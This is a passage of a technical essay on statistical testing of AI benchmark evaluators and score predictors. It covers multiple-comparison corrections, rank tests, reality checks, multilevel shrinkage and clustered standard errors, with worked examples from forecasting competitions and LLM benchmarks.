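The false discovery rate has another weakness, which matters when researchers choose their own benchmarks. Suppose they add ten easy benchmarks on which the evaluator has a p-value of 0.0001 each. The limit for the task with p = 0.040 in the table rises from 0.035 to 0.0425, so that task now passes even though its p-value hasn't changed. Under Holm's procedure, the same three of the original ten tasks still pass. I would use Holm when people will act on each finding separately, for example by dropping a benchmark because the evaluator seems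 to predict it. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for choosing which benchmarks to study further, where an occasional false positive does little harm.

Both procedures need enough data on each task. With only nine systems per benchmark, the smallest p-value a one-sided sign test can give is 1/512, or 0.00195. With 40 benchmarks, Holm's first limit is 0.00125, so the evaluator couldn't pass on any benchmark even if it won on all nine systems in every benchmark.

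### Finding the best evaluator

In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended Wilcoxon's test for comparing two machine-learning methods over many datasets, and the Friedman test for more than two. The Friedman test ranks the k methods on each of N tasks, averages each method's ranks and checks whether the averages differ by more than luck would explain. Its statistic is

12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of squared average ranks − k(k + 1)²/4)

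which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose four evaluators and a median have these average ranks over 20 tasks:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The statistic is 8 × (47.74 − 45) = 21.9, far above the 5% limit of 9.5, so the methods aren't all equally good. To find out which pairs differ, Demšar suggested the Nemenyi test, in which two average ranks have to differ by at least

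q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q depends on the number of methods. For five methods it is 2.728, and the required difference is 1.36. A beats D and the median, and B beats the median. C is 1.3 places ahead of the median, which isn't quite enough.

But the Nemenyi test corrects for comparing all ten pairs. If the researchers planned only to compare each evaluator with the median, they need just four comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for four lowers the required difference to 1.25. C then beats the median as well. Researchers who mainly want to know whether their evaluators beat a trivial predictor lose power by also testing them against one another.

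Multiple comparisons with the best, another rank-based test, identifies which methods might be the best. Forecasters use a version that puts an interval around each method's average rank, extending half the Nemenyi difference on either side. A method is significantly worse than the leader if their intervals don't overlap. Here that rules out D and the median, so A, B or C could be the best.

With more tasks, these tests can detect smaller differences between methods. With 24 methods, as in M3, and only 20 tasks, two average ranks would have to be about 8 places apart to differ significantly. With M3's 3,003 series, 0.66 is enough. All rank tests also share a weakness with average win rate, which is that adding or removing a third method can change the difference between two others.

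Halbert White's reality check, from 2000, works on the losses themselves and tests whether the best of many evaluators really beats the baseline:

1. Calculate each evaluator's average improvement over the baseline, and note the largest.
2. Draw tasks at random with replacement, using the same draw for every evaluator. For forecasts in sequence, draw blocks of neighbouring dates.
3. Recalculate each evaluator's average improvement on the draw and subtract its original average, so that none has any advantage except luck.
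4. Record the largest result, and repeat the draw a thousand times or more.
5. The p-value is the share of draws in which the largest result is at least as large as the original one.

Because all evaluators share the same draw, the procedure accounts for how similar they are. It counts ten near-copies of one evaluator as little more than one, whereas Bonferroni would count them as ten.

Testing evaluators that are much worse than the baseline can make the reality check miss a good one, because the subtraction in step 3 treats them all as equal to the baseline. Suppose one evaluator is 2 standard errors better than the baseline, which has a p-value of 2.3% on its own. If its builders also tested nine independent evaluators that were much worse than the baseline, and all ten have equally variable results, the p-value rises to about 21%. Peter Hansen's 2005 test fixes this by dividing each improvement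 by its standard error and leaving clearly inferior evaluators at their poor averages, so they rarely produce the largest result. With 100 observations, an evaluator is clearly inferior if it is at least 1.75 standard errors worse than the baseline.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, doesn't need a baseline. It tests whether all the methods have equal expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst method and tests the rest, repeating until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining methods include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If researchers enter the median as one of the methods and it stays in the final set, they haven't shown that any evaluator beats it.

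All of these procedures require a complete list of what the researchers tried, including any evaluators they abandoned after a poor first result, because those could also have won by chance.

### The best of 19 models on TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of research judgment, shows how much selection can matter. It tests whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

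The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. A model that guesses would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, so Fable 5 is 1.9 standard errors above chance. A guessing model would do at least this well 2.8% of the time. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and every other model as within two standard deviations of chance.

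But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 were guessing independently, at least one would reach 60% about 41% of the time. On average, the best would score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ran from about 41% to 60%, so the whole spread is close to what 19 guessers would produce.

This calculation is only approximate. Models from the same developer probably make similar judgments, which reduces the number of independent attempts. Each score is an average over two prompts and both orders of the proposals. A model that always picked the first proposal would score exactly 50%, so a model that often changes its answer when the order is swapped has a standard error smaller than 5.2 points. But the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, some up to ten times, which probably makes the standard error larger.

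The strongest evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It also rose, from 46% to 58%, when the model rated one proposal at a time. These results are encouraging, but both experiments used the same pairs, and Fable 5 was the only one of five models to improve in both. Baig and colleagues also tried four ways of instructing the five models, and the 20 results ranged from 35% to 66%. Reporting the 66% as the best score on the benchmark would make the selection problem worse.

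Selection is much less of a problem for the claim that models are worse than experts. The gap between 77% and 60% is about 2.5 standard errors if the two figures are independent, and choosing the best model makes the gap look smaller. The evidence for the value of the discussions also remains fairly strong after accounting for selection. Baig and colleagues compared agreement between researchers at three levels of confidence, before and after discussion. The highest of the six figures was 68%, on 65 pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. This is 2.9 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 1% after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, though these pairs also share proposals and raters.

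The cleanest way to settle whether Fable 5 has skill is to test it alone on new pairs. If its true accuracy is 60%, about 150 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test. Testing all 19 models again with a Bonferroni correction would take about 330 pairs for the same chance of detecting Fable 5's skill.

### The dispute over significance tests

Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) used multiple comparisons to test the published conclusions of M3, comparing each method with the best method and with the average. Some methods were significantly better than others, and complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones, as Makridakis and Hibon had concluded. The accuracy measures agreed significantly with one another. But the tests did not show that a combination of methods was better than the individual methods in it.

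Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, objected to that last result in particular. The M3 combination's error was 4.7% lower than its typical component's, but Koning and colleagues had tested it against the best component. A forecaster rarely knows in advance which component will be best, so Armstrong considers the typical one the right comparison. He also lists 30 earlier comparisons, and the combination beat the typical component in all of them, by 12.5% on average. A practitioner who read only "not proven" might wrongly give up combining forecasts.

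Armstrong is right about the baseline, but that isn't an argument against testing. His list would easily pass a sign test against the typical component, since the probability of winning all 30 comparisons by luck is about one in a billion. The evidence is weaker than that, because the comparisons come from 25 papers and journals may have preferred to publish successes, but the test would still have supported him.

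He also disputed the finding about accuracy measures, because readers might take it to mean that the choice of measure hardly matters. Armstrong's earlier work had found that the most accurate method often depends on the measure, especially with few series. The two findings are compatible, since two measures can rank 24 methods very similarly and still put different methods first, as sMAPE and MASE do with Theta and Comb in M4.

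Armstrong argues that significance tests harm science even when researchers do them correctly. They often test a hypothesis that nobody believes, such as that the price of cars has no effect on sales, so rejecting it teaches nothing. Journals are biased against nonsignificant results, and readers tend to treat "not significant" as "no effect". In 38 mail surveys that Armstrong examined with Malcolm Wright, significance tests led researchers to conclude in 92% of cases that they didn't need to adjust for people who hadn't replied. Wright and Armstrong estimated that 111 variables in those surveys did need adjusting.

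He wants researchers to report effect sizes, intervals, replications and meta-analyses instead. He accepts that tests may be useful elsewhere, for example in quality control or for deciding what a scientist should study next. According to Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?*, he had thought until about two years earlier that they had limited uses in research.

The journal published replies by Ord (2007, *Comments on "Significance tests harm progress in forecasting"*), Goodwin (2007, *Should we be using significance tests in forecasting research?*) and Herman Stekler, one of Koning's co-authors. Armstrong summarises them in his response, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted*. All three accepted that researchers often misuse tests and that readers misinterpret even properly conducted ones, but two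 rejected Armstrong's claim that tests are unnecessary.

The objection to empty hypotheses is weak for learned evaluators, because an evaluator may well be no better than a median, and a developer about to pay for it needs to know. Armstrong's point about effect sizes is stronger. With thousands of cases, an improvement of 0.1 points can be statistically significant but worthless, and with ten cases, a useful improvement can easily fail the test.

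Reporting intervals instead of tests doesn't remove the problem of multiple comparisons. A 95% interval that excludes zero is equivalent to a two-sided test that is significant at the 5% level. If researchers publish forty 95% intervals for an evaluator with no skill, about two will exclude zero, and readers will notice those two. Replication is a much better remedy because a chance result is unlikely to recur.

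### Shrinking the estimates

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima offered another alternative in 2012. They argue that researchers usually don't need to correct for multiple comparisons if they estimate all the effects together in a multilevel model. Such a model assumes that the true improvements on different tasks vary around a common average. It estimates both the average and the variation, then pulls each task's estimate towards the average:

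shrunk estimate = average + w × (task's own estimate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true improvements between tasks, and σ² is the squared standard error of one task's estimate. Suppose an evaluator's improvements on 40 benchmarks average 0.5 points and have a variance of 5, and each has a standard error of 2 points. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 4, which leaves 1 for τ², so w is 1/5. For a benchmark with an apparent improvement of 5 points, the possible reports are:

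| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Bonferroni for 40 intervals | 5.0 | −1.5 to 11.5 |
| Multilevel model | 1.4 | −0.4 to 3.2 |

The last interval treats the average and τ² as known, so it is slightly too narrow. Both Bonferroni and the multilevel model prevent a confident claim about this benchmark. But Bonferroni leaves the estimate at 5 points, which is probably much too high because large estimates tend to include errors in the evaluator's favor. The multilevel estimate of 1.4 points is a better guide to what a developer would gain by using the evaluator on this benchmark. The model also gives a 94% probability that the improvement is positive, which is more informative than "not significant".

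Gelman and colleagues also question the hypothesis behind the usual corrections, that the true effect is exactly zero. They think this is rarely the case, so they worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or exaggerating its size. That seems reasonable for the improvement on each benchmark, but it is less convincing for a comparison with a strong baseline, because an evaluator can match the baseline exactly by learning to copy it.

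Shrinkage works well only if the model is roughly right. If an evaluator is excellent on mathematics benchmarks and useless on the others, shrinking all its results toward one average pulls the mathematics results down too far, so the model should give each subject its own average. With only five or six tasks, τ² can't be estimated precisely, and the amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. A multilevel model also doesn't guarantee a limit on the family-wise error rate, so it may not satisfy a regulator or customer who wants one.

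The same model can shrink the scores of many evaluators on one benchmark. On TASTE, the 19 models' scores vary about as much as they would from guessing, so the estimate of τ² would be close to zero and Fable 5's 60% would move most of the way to the models' average.

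## Benchmark cases that are not independent

Standard significance tests and bootstraps treat every case as separate evidence. If a results file held four copies of each case, they would halve the standard error of the average improvement, although the copies add no information. Cases in AI evaluation are rarely exact copies, but they often share errors because they have something in common:

- The same benchmark. If a benchmark is much harder than its description suggests, an evaluator will probably overestimate every system on it.
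- The same questions. Systems tend to fail on the same questions, and some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or repeat a question in several languages.
- The same system or model family. An evaluator that overrates a model usually does so on most benchmarks and at every level of reasoning effort.
- The same source paper. Results from one paper share its prompts, its grading and its mistakes. The 79 new records on which Park and colleagues tested GPT-5 came from only 52 papers.
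- The same evaluator prompt. If a researcher uses one prompt for every case, an unlucky wording or example can shift all the predictions together.

When every case uses the same prompt, adding cases gives a better estimate of how well that prompt works, but a claim about language models in general needs several prompts.

Forecasting competitions have the same problem. *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes a "correlator" that a team of 24 students and one instructor applied to M4's 4,227 daily series. It took the last 14 days of a series and searched the whole collection for another 14-day stretch with a correlation of at least 0.9999. If it found one, it rescaled the values that followed it and used them as the forecast.

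After the team fixed two bugs, the correlator applied to 518 series, where its error was 9% of the error from repeating the last value. Over all the daily series, the team's other methods had a skill of 0.5%, and adding the correlator raised this to 9.7%, so almost all of the skill came from an eighth of the series.

Ingel and colleagues later found 1,004 daily series with a long, nearly exact match elsewhere in the data. In 26% of its uses, the correlator had copied from later dates, which no real forecaster could do. The researchers suspect that errors in the source databases, such as duplicated or misdated series, explain the rest. An AI evaluator could gain in the same way if its training data contained a near-copy of a test benchmark.

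M5 deliberately used dependent data, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe in *The M5 Accuracy competition* as "grouped, highly correlated series". According to *M5 accuracy competition*, teams forecast 30,490 series at the lowest level and added them up to get the other 12,350. A bad forecast for a popular product therefore counted again in the totals for its department, store and state. All the series also covered the same 28 days, so adding products couldn't average out the effects of an unusual month.

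### Overlap between AI benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that benchmark scores are "clearly not independent measurements". In groups of models with complete scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The first factor is roughly general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found similar overlap among 54 benchmarks run with AI agents. They tested eight models, each with two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools), then hid half of each combination's scores. Predicting each hidden score with its benchmark's mean gave a median error of 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that used the other benchmarks reduced the error to 0.063, a skill of 46%.

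That skill is probably somewhat overstated. Each model appears twice, once with each harness, so when one of its scores is hidden, the score with the other harness is visible about half the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one setting per model because near-duplicates would have made prediction trivial.

Shi and colleagues also selected benchmarks one at a time, always taking the one least correlated with those already selected. After they had selected 12 of the 54, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Twelve is only a rough estimate of how many distinct benchmarks the set contains, since the 0.7 threshold is arbitrary and the correlations come from only eight models. The overlap also varies widely between benchmarks. The median error was 0.004 on HumanEvalFix, a test of repairing code, but 0.221 on ResearchCodeBench, which asks agents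 to implement code from research papers.

Correlated scores don't always produce correlated errors. If an evaluator knew each system's general strength exactly, that strength would not contribute to its errors. But an evaluator that overestimates a system's strength will predict scores that are too high on almost all of that system's cases. The baseline's errors also depend on the system. Predicting the benchmark mean works well for an average system and badly for a very strong one, so an evaluator has more room to beat the baseline on all the strong system's cases.

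### Effective sample size

Suppose that n cases fall into clusters of m and that the paired difference in loss has variance σ² on every case. Two differences from the same cluster have a correlation of r, and differences from separate clusters are uncorrelated. Each case then contributes its own variance and m − 1 covariances of rσ² to the variance of the total. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

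n × (σ² + (m − 1)rσ²) / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Independent cases would give σ² divided by their number, so the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0, every case counts in full. If r is 1, each cluster counts as one case. Here are some values for clusters that are benchmarks:

| Cases | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 benchmarks × 20 systems | 200 | 103 | 42 | 19 | 10 |
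| 10 benchmarks × 40 systems | 400 | 136 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 benchmarks × 20 systems | 400 | 205 | 83 | 38 | 20 |

Even a correlation (r) of 0.05 between cases on the same benchmark nearly halves the effective sample size of 200 cases spread evenly over 10 benchmarks. When r is 0.2, doubling the number of systems raises the effective sample size from 42 to 45, while doubling the number of benchmarks raises it to 83. Adding systems can't raise it above the number of benchmarks divided by r, which is 50 for 10 benchmarks when r is 0.2. Ling and colleagues' formula for the error that systems share has a similar limit.

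Unequal cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. In the formula, m is then replaced by the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. Suppose there are 100 cases on 10 benchmarks and r is 0.2. The effective sample size is 36 if each benchmark has 10 cases, but 14 if one benchmark has 55 cases and the other nine have 5 each.

### Clustered standard errors

Researchers seldom know r, but they can calculate a standard error that allows for it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the best-known guide for AI evaluation. Where questions come in groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, with the number of clusters reported beside the number of questions. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical population. He also recommends reporting standard errors in general, comparing models by their paired differences on each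 question, and checking in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the expected difference.

For the average paired difference, the clustered standard error is

(1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

where a deviation is a case's difference minus the overall average. If the deviations in a cluster have the same sign, they add up before squaring and make the standard error larger. Miller's figures for Anthropic's models show how much this can matter. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the standard errors.

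| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions in 10 languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information about a model's average score. Both test reading comprehension, so researchers can't guess the correction for non-independent questions from the type of test.

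Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking six times reduces it by five-ninths. The reduction cannot exceed two-thirds, however many times each question is asked. The effective sample size formula gives the same results when r is 1/3.

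An example with three systems on four benchmarks shows how clustering can change a conclusion. The table gives the baseline's error minus the evaluator's, in points.

| Benchmark | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| D | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The average improvement is 3 points. If the 12 cases were independent, the standard error would be 1.0 and a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.01. The clustered standard error is 1.6, or 1.9 after the usual correction for having only four clusters, and the p-value rises to 0.21. When clusters are equal in size, averaging each benchmark first and running an ordinary t-test on the four averages gives exactly the same result, and is often easiest to explain.

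A cluster bootstrap does the same job for more complicated measures, such as a skill score, by resampling whole benchmarks with all their cases.

### Clustering by benchmark and system at once

Cases can share errors through their benchmark and through their system. Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller published the standard correction in 2011:

variance = variance clustered by benchmark + variance clustered by system − variance without clustering

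The subtraction keeps each case's own variance, which both clustered variances include, from being counted twice. If the three standard errors are 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, the combined one is √(2.56 + 1.44 − 1.00) = 1.73. If each system appears only once per benchmark, the bootstrap version draws benchmarks and systems separately, so a case counts six times if its benchmark is drawn twice and its system three times.

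The correction works poorly on small tables. On the four benchmarks and three systems above, it gives 1.38, less than the 1.62 from clustering by benchmark alone. It can also give a negative variance.

### Too few clusters

Every clustered method estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, so it is unreliable when there are only a few clusters. Suppose an evaluator's average improvements on seven equally large benchmarks are independent draws from a normal distribution. A 90% interval from a cluster bootstrap will contain the true average only about 82% of the time, because resampling seven values understates their variance by a seventh and the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the variance. An interval based on the t-distribution with six degrees of freedom corrects both problems and is about 28% wider.

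*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how much a sample can shrink when its cases are not independent. The study forecast whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would name certain brands when buyers asked for software, and scored the forecasts about 20 days later on 648 yes-or-no labels. Those labels came from 162 answers to 54 questions, which were versions of nine basic questions in three languages and for two markets.

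Forecasts based on each question's earlier answers beat three simpler baselines on all nine basic questions. Żatuchin tested this result by reversing the signs of the nine improvements in every possible combination. With each question as a cluster, the p-value is 2/512, or 0.0039, the smallest that nine clusters allow. There are arguably fewer than nine clusters, because the questions cover three kinds of software with four brands each. With three clusters, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25.

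Later papers have extended Miller's methods to other designs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a random-effects model to compare more than two language models, with Miller's paired comparison as a special case. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, resamples questions and keeps the results of all twelve models on each question together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one cluster, which groups 195 prompt identifiers into 75 clusters.

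*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and corrects for multiple tests, and notes that all of its routines are decades old. Small samples remain difficult. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, cites a position paper that advises against Miller's normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For clustered data, the main concern is having too few clusters.

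### Testing Claude's estimates

Shan and colleagues ran several tests of their predictor for the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, and how strong the results look depends on what each test counts as a case. The predictor first asks Claude Opus 5.5 what share of a benchmark's questions a system will answer correctly. The prompt contains up to eight sample questions and the system's name, provider, release date, harness and reasoning effort. It also includes eight worked examples, each with questions from a public benchmark, a system and its measured accuracy.

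The predictor pulls Claude's estimate q a quarter of the way towards one half, so m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5). After n revealed answers, k of them correct, the basic prediction is

(k + 4m) / (n + 4)

If Claude estimates 90%, m is 0.80. After two correct answers out of three, the prediction is then 5.2/7, or 74%, while Laplace's rule would give 60%. The full predictor also uses Claude's ratings of how hard each question is, other systems' answers, and answers to similar or identical questions.

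In the 90 simulated competition runs, most of the full predictor's skill over Laplace's rule came from Claude's estimates of the systems:

| Version | Score (lower is better) | Skill over Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.2020 | 0% |
| Without Claude | 0.2012 | 0.4% |
| Claude's question ratings only | 0.1992 | 1.4% |
| Claude's system estimates only | 0.1941 | 3.9% |
| Both | 0.1924 | 4.8% |

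Using the system estimates improved the score by 0.0071, with a standard error of 0.0009. That standard error treats each of the 90 simulated runs as an independent observation, although they all draw from the same public benchmarks. Running 9,000 simulations would make it about ten times smaller without adding any benchmarks. It therefore measures the noise in the simulation and gives little information about how the predictor would do on new benchmarks.

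Shan and colleagues also ran simulations on eight benchmarks that they hadn't used in development. The system estimates improved the score by 0.0011, with a 90% interval from an improvement of 0.009 to a worsening of 0.007. The score improved on five benchmarks and got worse on three, with changes from −0.021 to +0.023. The result is compatible both with no effect and with the full improvement seen in development.

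### Release date as a baseline

Newer systems are usually better, so a trivial baseline for ranking two systems is to pick the newer one. On benchmarks that Shan and colleagues downloaded after their final submission, this baseline was right for 64% of pairs. Claude, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon were right for 77% to 80%.

There were 4,181 pairs but only 357 cases, so each case appears in about 23 pairs on average. Counting pairs also gives more weight to benchmarks with many systems, since a benchmark with 30 systems supplies 435 pairs and one with five supplies 10. When each benchmark counts once, the models are right 71% to 75% of the time and the release-date baseline is right 63% of the time. This lowers the models' skill over the release-date baseline from 36–44% to 22–32%.

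Claude relied almost entirely on the systems' names. In a larger test, it ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly with only the names and 82.0% with the full descriptions. If Claude misjudges a system because of its name, it is therefore likely to repeat the error on every benchmark that includes that system.

Claude could also have read published results for these systems during training. Shan and colleagues therefore tested it on 44 systems released after its training cutoff, using a table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark scores. Claude was 8 percentage points more accurate than ranking by release date (90% interval 5 to 12), compared with 16 points for older systems. A regression on features of the name, the provider and the release date lost about as much accuracy on the newer systems as Claude did, so they are also harder to rank without a language model. Claude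 was only 3 points better than the regression, and the interval reached zero.

Claude's remaining advantage over the release date came from comparing systems by Anthropic and OpenAI with those of other developers. Within either group, Claude did no better than the release date. Its apparent advantage across 26 benchmarks may therefore come from little more than knowing that two developers usually make stronger models. Resampling benchmarks can't reveal this weakness, because the same developers appear on all of them.

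On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude's accuracy at ordering pairs was only 2 points higher than that of the release date, with an interval from −1 to +6. With each benchmark weighted equally, GPT-4.1, an older model, was 21 points better than the release date on benchmarks from before its cutoff and 4 points worse on later ones. With each pair weighted equally, its lead fell from 14 points to 3. Release date is so easy to obtain that any study of this kind should include it as a baseline.

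### 39 cases or seven benchmarks

The competition's trial runs gave Shan and colleagues a test on hidden benchmarks. Five of the runs used Claude's estimates of the systems without its question ratings. Before the first answer, the estimates lowered the error below that of a 50% guess on 33 of 39 cases. These cases came from seven benchmarks, and on average the estimates helped on six of them. The one-sided sign test gives very different results for the two counts:

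| Unit | Improved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 33 of 39 | 0.000007 |
| Benchmark | 6 of 7 | 0.0625 |

The small p-value assumes that the cases are independent and that each has an even chance of success. Before any answers arrive, Claude beats the 50% guess whenever its estimate is closer to the system's true accuracy. Suppose three systems score 80%, 85% and 90% on an easy benchmark, and Claude starts from 70% for all three. It wins all three cases through one correct guess, that the benchmark is easy, without distinguishing between the systems.

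Shan and colleagues also report an average Brier score of 0.199 before the first answer, with a 90% interval from 0.166 to 0.227. They calculated this interval properly, by resampling the seven benchmarks instead of the 39 cases. Always guessing 50% scores 0.250, so the interval corresponds to a skill score between 9% and 34%.

The bootstrap interval excludes 0.250, but the sign test by benchmark narrowly misses the 5% level. With one loss among seven benchmarks, the sign test's p-value is 0.0625 however small the loss is, and this one was only 0.018, compared with an average improvement of 0.051. The bootstrap interval is too narrow with only seven clusters, but widening it by 28% gives roughly 0.157 to 0.235, which still excludes 0.250.

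This is reasonable evidence that the estimates help before the first answer, but much weaker than 33 wins out of 39 suggests. Results were less encouraging on the eight public benchmarks left out of development, where the Brier score before the first answer improved on five, but by only 0.003 on average over all eight. Including the trial runs, the score improved on 11 of 15 benchmarks, for a p-value of 0.06.

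### A fixed set or new benchmarks

A developer might object that clustering is unnecessary because the company uses only these benchmarks. That is a good argument if the claim is limited to them. The economists Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge argue that the need to cluster depends on how researchers obtained their data, and that correlation within clusters isn't enough to justify it. If the sample contains every cluster of interest, clustering can greatly overstate the uncertainty.

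What to resample therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim about | Resample |
|---|---|
| These systems on these benchmarks | Answers to the same questions |
| New systems on these benchmarks | Systems or model families |
| These systems on new benchmarks | Benchmarks |
| New systems on new benchmarks | Both |

In the example with three systems and four benchmarks, the systems' average improvements are 2, 3 and 4 points. For new systems on the same four benchmarks, the standard error is 0.58 and the p-value is 0.035. For the same systems on new benchmarks, the p-value is 0.21. The evaluator is useful to a developer who always runs these four benchmarks, but there is little evidence that it would help with a fifth.

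The same distinction applies to questions within a benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, develops methods for both kinds of claim. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, calls accuracy on the existing questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes the variation from sampling the questions.

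Most claims about learned evaluators go beyond a fixed set of cases. A company does not need to predict scores it has already measured, so it needs the evaluator to work at least on new systems. The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition uses hidden benchmarks, so the sign test on seven benchmarks is more relevant to it than the one on 39 cases. The test on cases is closer to testing a claim about new systems on the same seven benchmarks, though it should still account for the fact that systems from the same family are not independent.

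Even with clustering by benchmark, the results support only claims about benchmarks similar to those in the sample. The competition split its benchmarks at random, so results from the public pool are a fair guide to the private one. A benchmark released next year may be quite different. The eight benchmarks released after Claude's training cutoff are better evidence for new benchmarks, and on those Claude was barely better than the release-date baseline.

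## One evaluation report, worked from the errors to the finding

This constructed example is small enough to check by hand. An evaluator uses a benchmark's description to predict what percentage of the questions a system will answer correctly. Its builders test it on five new benchmarks, with four systems on each. Their baseline always predicts 60%, the median score in their development cases.

To keep the arithmetic short, all four systems get the same score and the same prediction from the evaluator on each benchmark. Each row of the table therefore stands for four identical cases.

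| Benchmark | Actual score | Baseline's error | Evaluator's error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| D | 70 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| E | 65 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Total | – | 55 | 46 | – |

Real systems would differ from one another, so this is an extreme case of errors that cluster by benchmark.

### Skill, wins and p-values

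The ratio of total errors is 46/55 = 0.84, a skill of 16%. The geometric mean of the relative errors is the fifth root of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2, or 0.92, a skill of 8%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.1/5 = 1.02, a skill of −2%.

The three averages disagree because the evaluator's error is half the baseline's on benchmark A and twice the baseline's on benchmark E. These two results cancel in the geometric mean, but A counts for more in the ratio of totals and E in the arithmetic mean. The skill score also depends heavily on which benchmarks the builders happened to include. Calculated from the ratio of totals, it would fall from 16% to −3% without A and rise to 28% without E.

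The evaluator wins 16 of the 20 cases and 4 of the 5 benchmarks. Both win rates are 80%, but the one-sided sign test gives them different p-values. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 fair coin tosses, 6,196 have 16 or more wins, so the p-value for the cases is 0.006. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, 6 have four or more wins, so the p-value for the benchmarks is 0.19. The benchmark p-value is the right one for a claim about new benchmarks, because the other three systems on each benchmark only repeat the first system's result.

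An interval for the geometric-mean skill takes four steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each relative error. This gives −0.69, −0.22, −0.11, −0.11 and 0.69, with an average of −0.087 and a standard deviation of 0.50.
2. Divide the standard deviation by √5 to get a standard error of 0.22.
3. Go 2.78 standard errors to either side of the average, as the t-distribution requires for a 95% interval with five observations. The limits are −0.71 and 0.53.
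4. Take exponentials to return to relative errors, 0.49 and 1.70, and subtract each from 1.

The interval runs from about −70% to 51%. On an average new benchmark, the evaluator's error might be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 times the baseline's. The calculation assumes the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, and five values are too few to check this.

Counting the 20 cases as independent would shrink the interval to between −14% and 26%. Even that interval includes zero, although the sign test on the same cases gives p = 0.006. The sign test doesn't measure how badly the evaluator does on E.

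The builders can't support a claim about a single benchmark either. If the evaluator wins on all four systems, the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is the lowest possible. A fifth system would make a p-value below 5% possible. To test all five benchmarks separately with Holm's correction, the builders would need at least seven systems on each, because the first threshold is 0.01 and winning on all of six systems gives 0.016.

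### The headline and the finding

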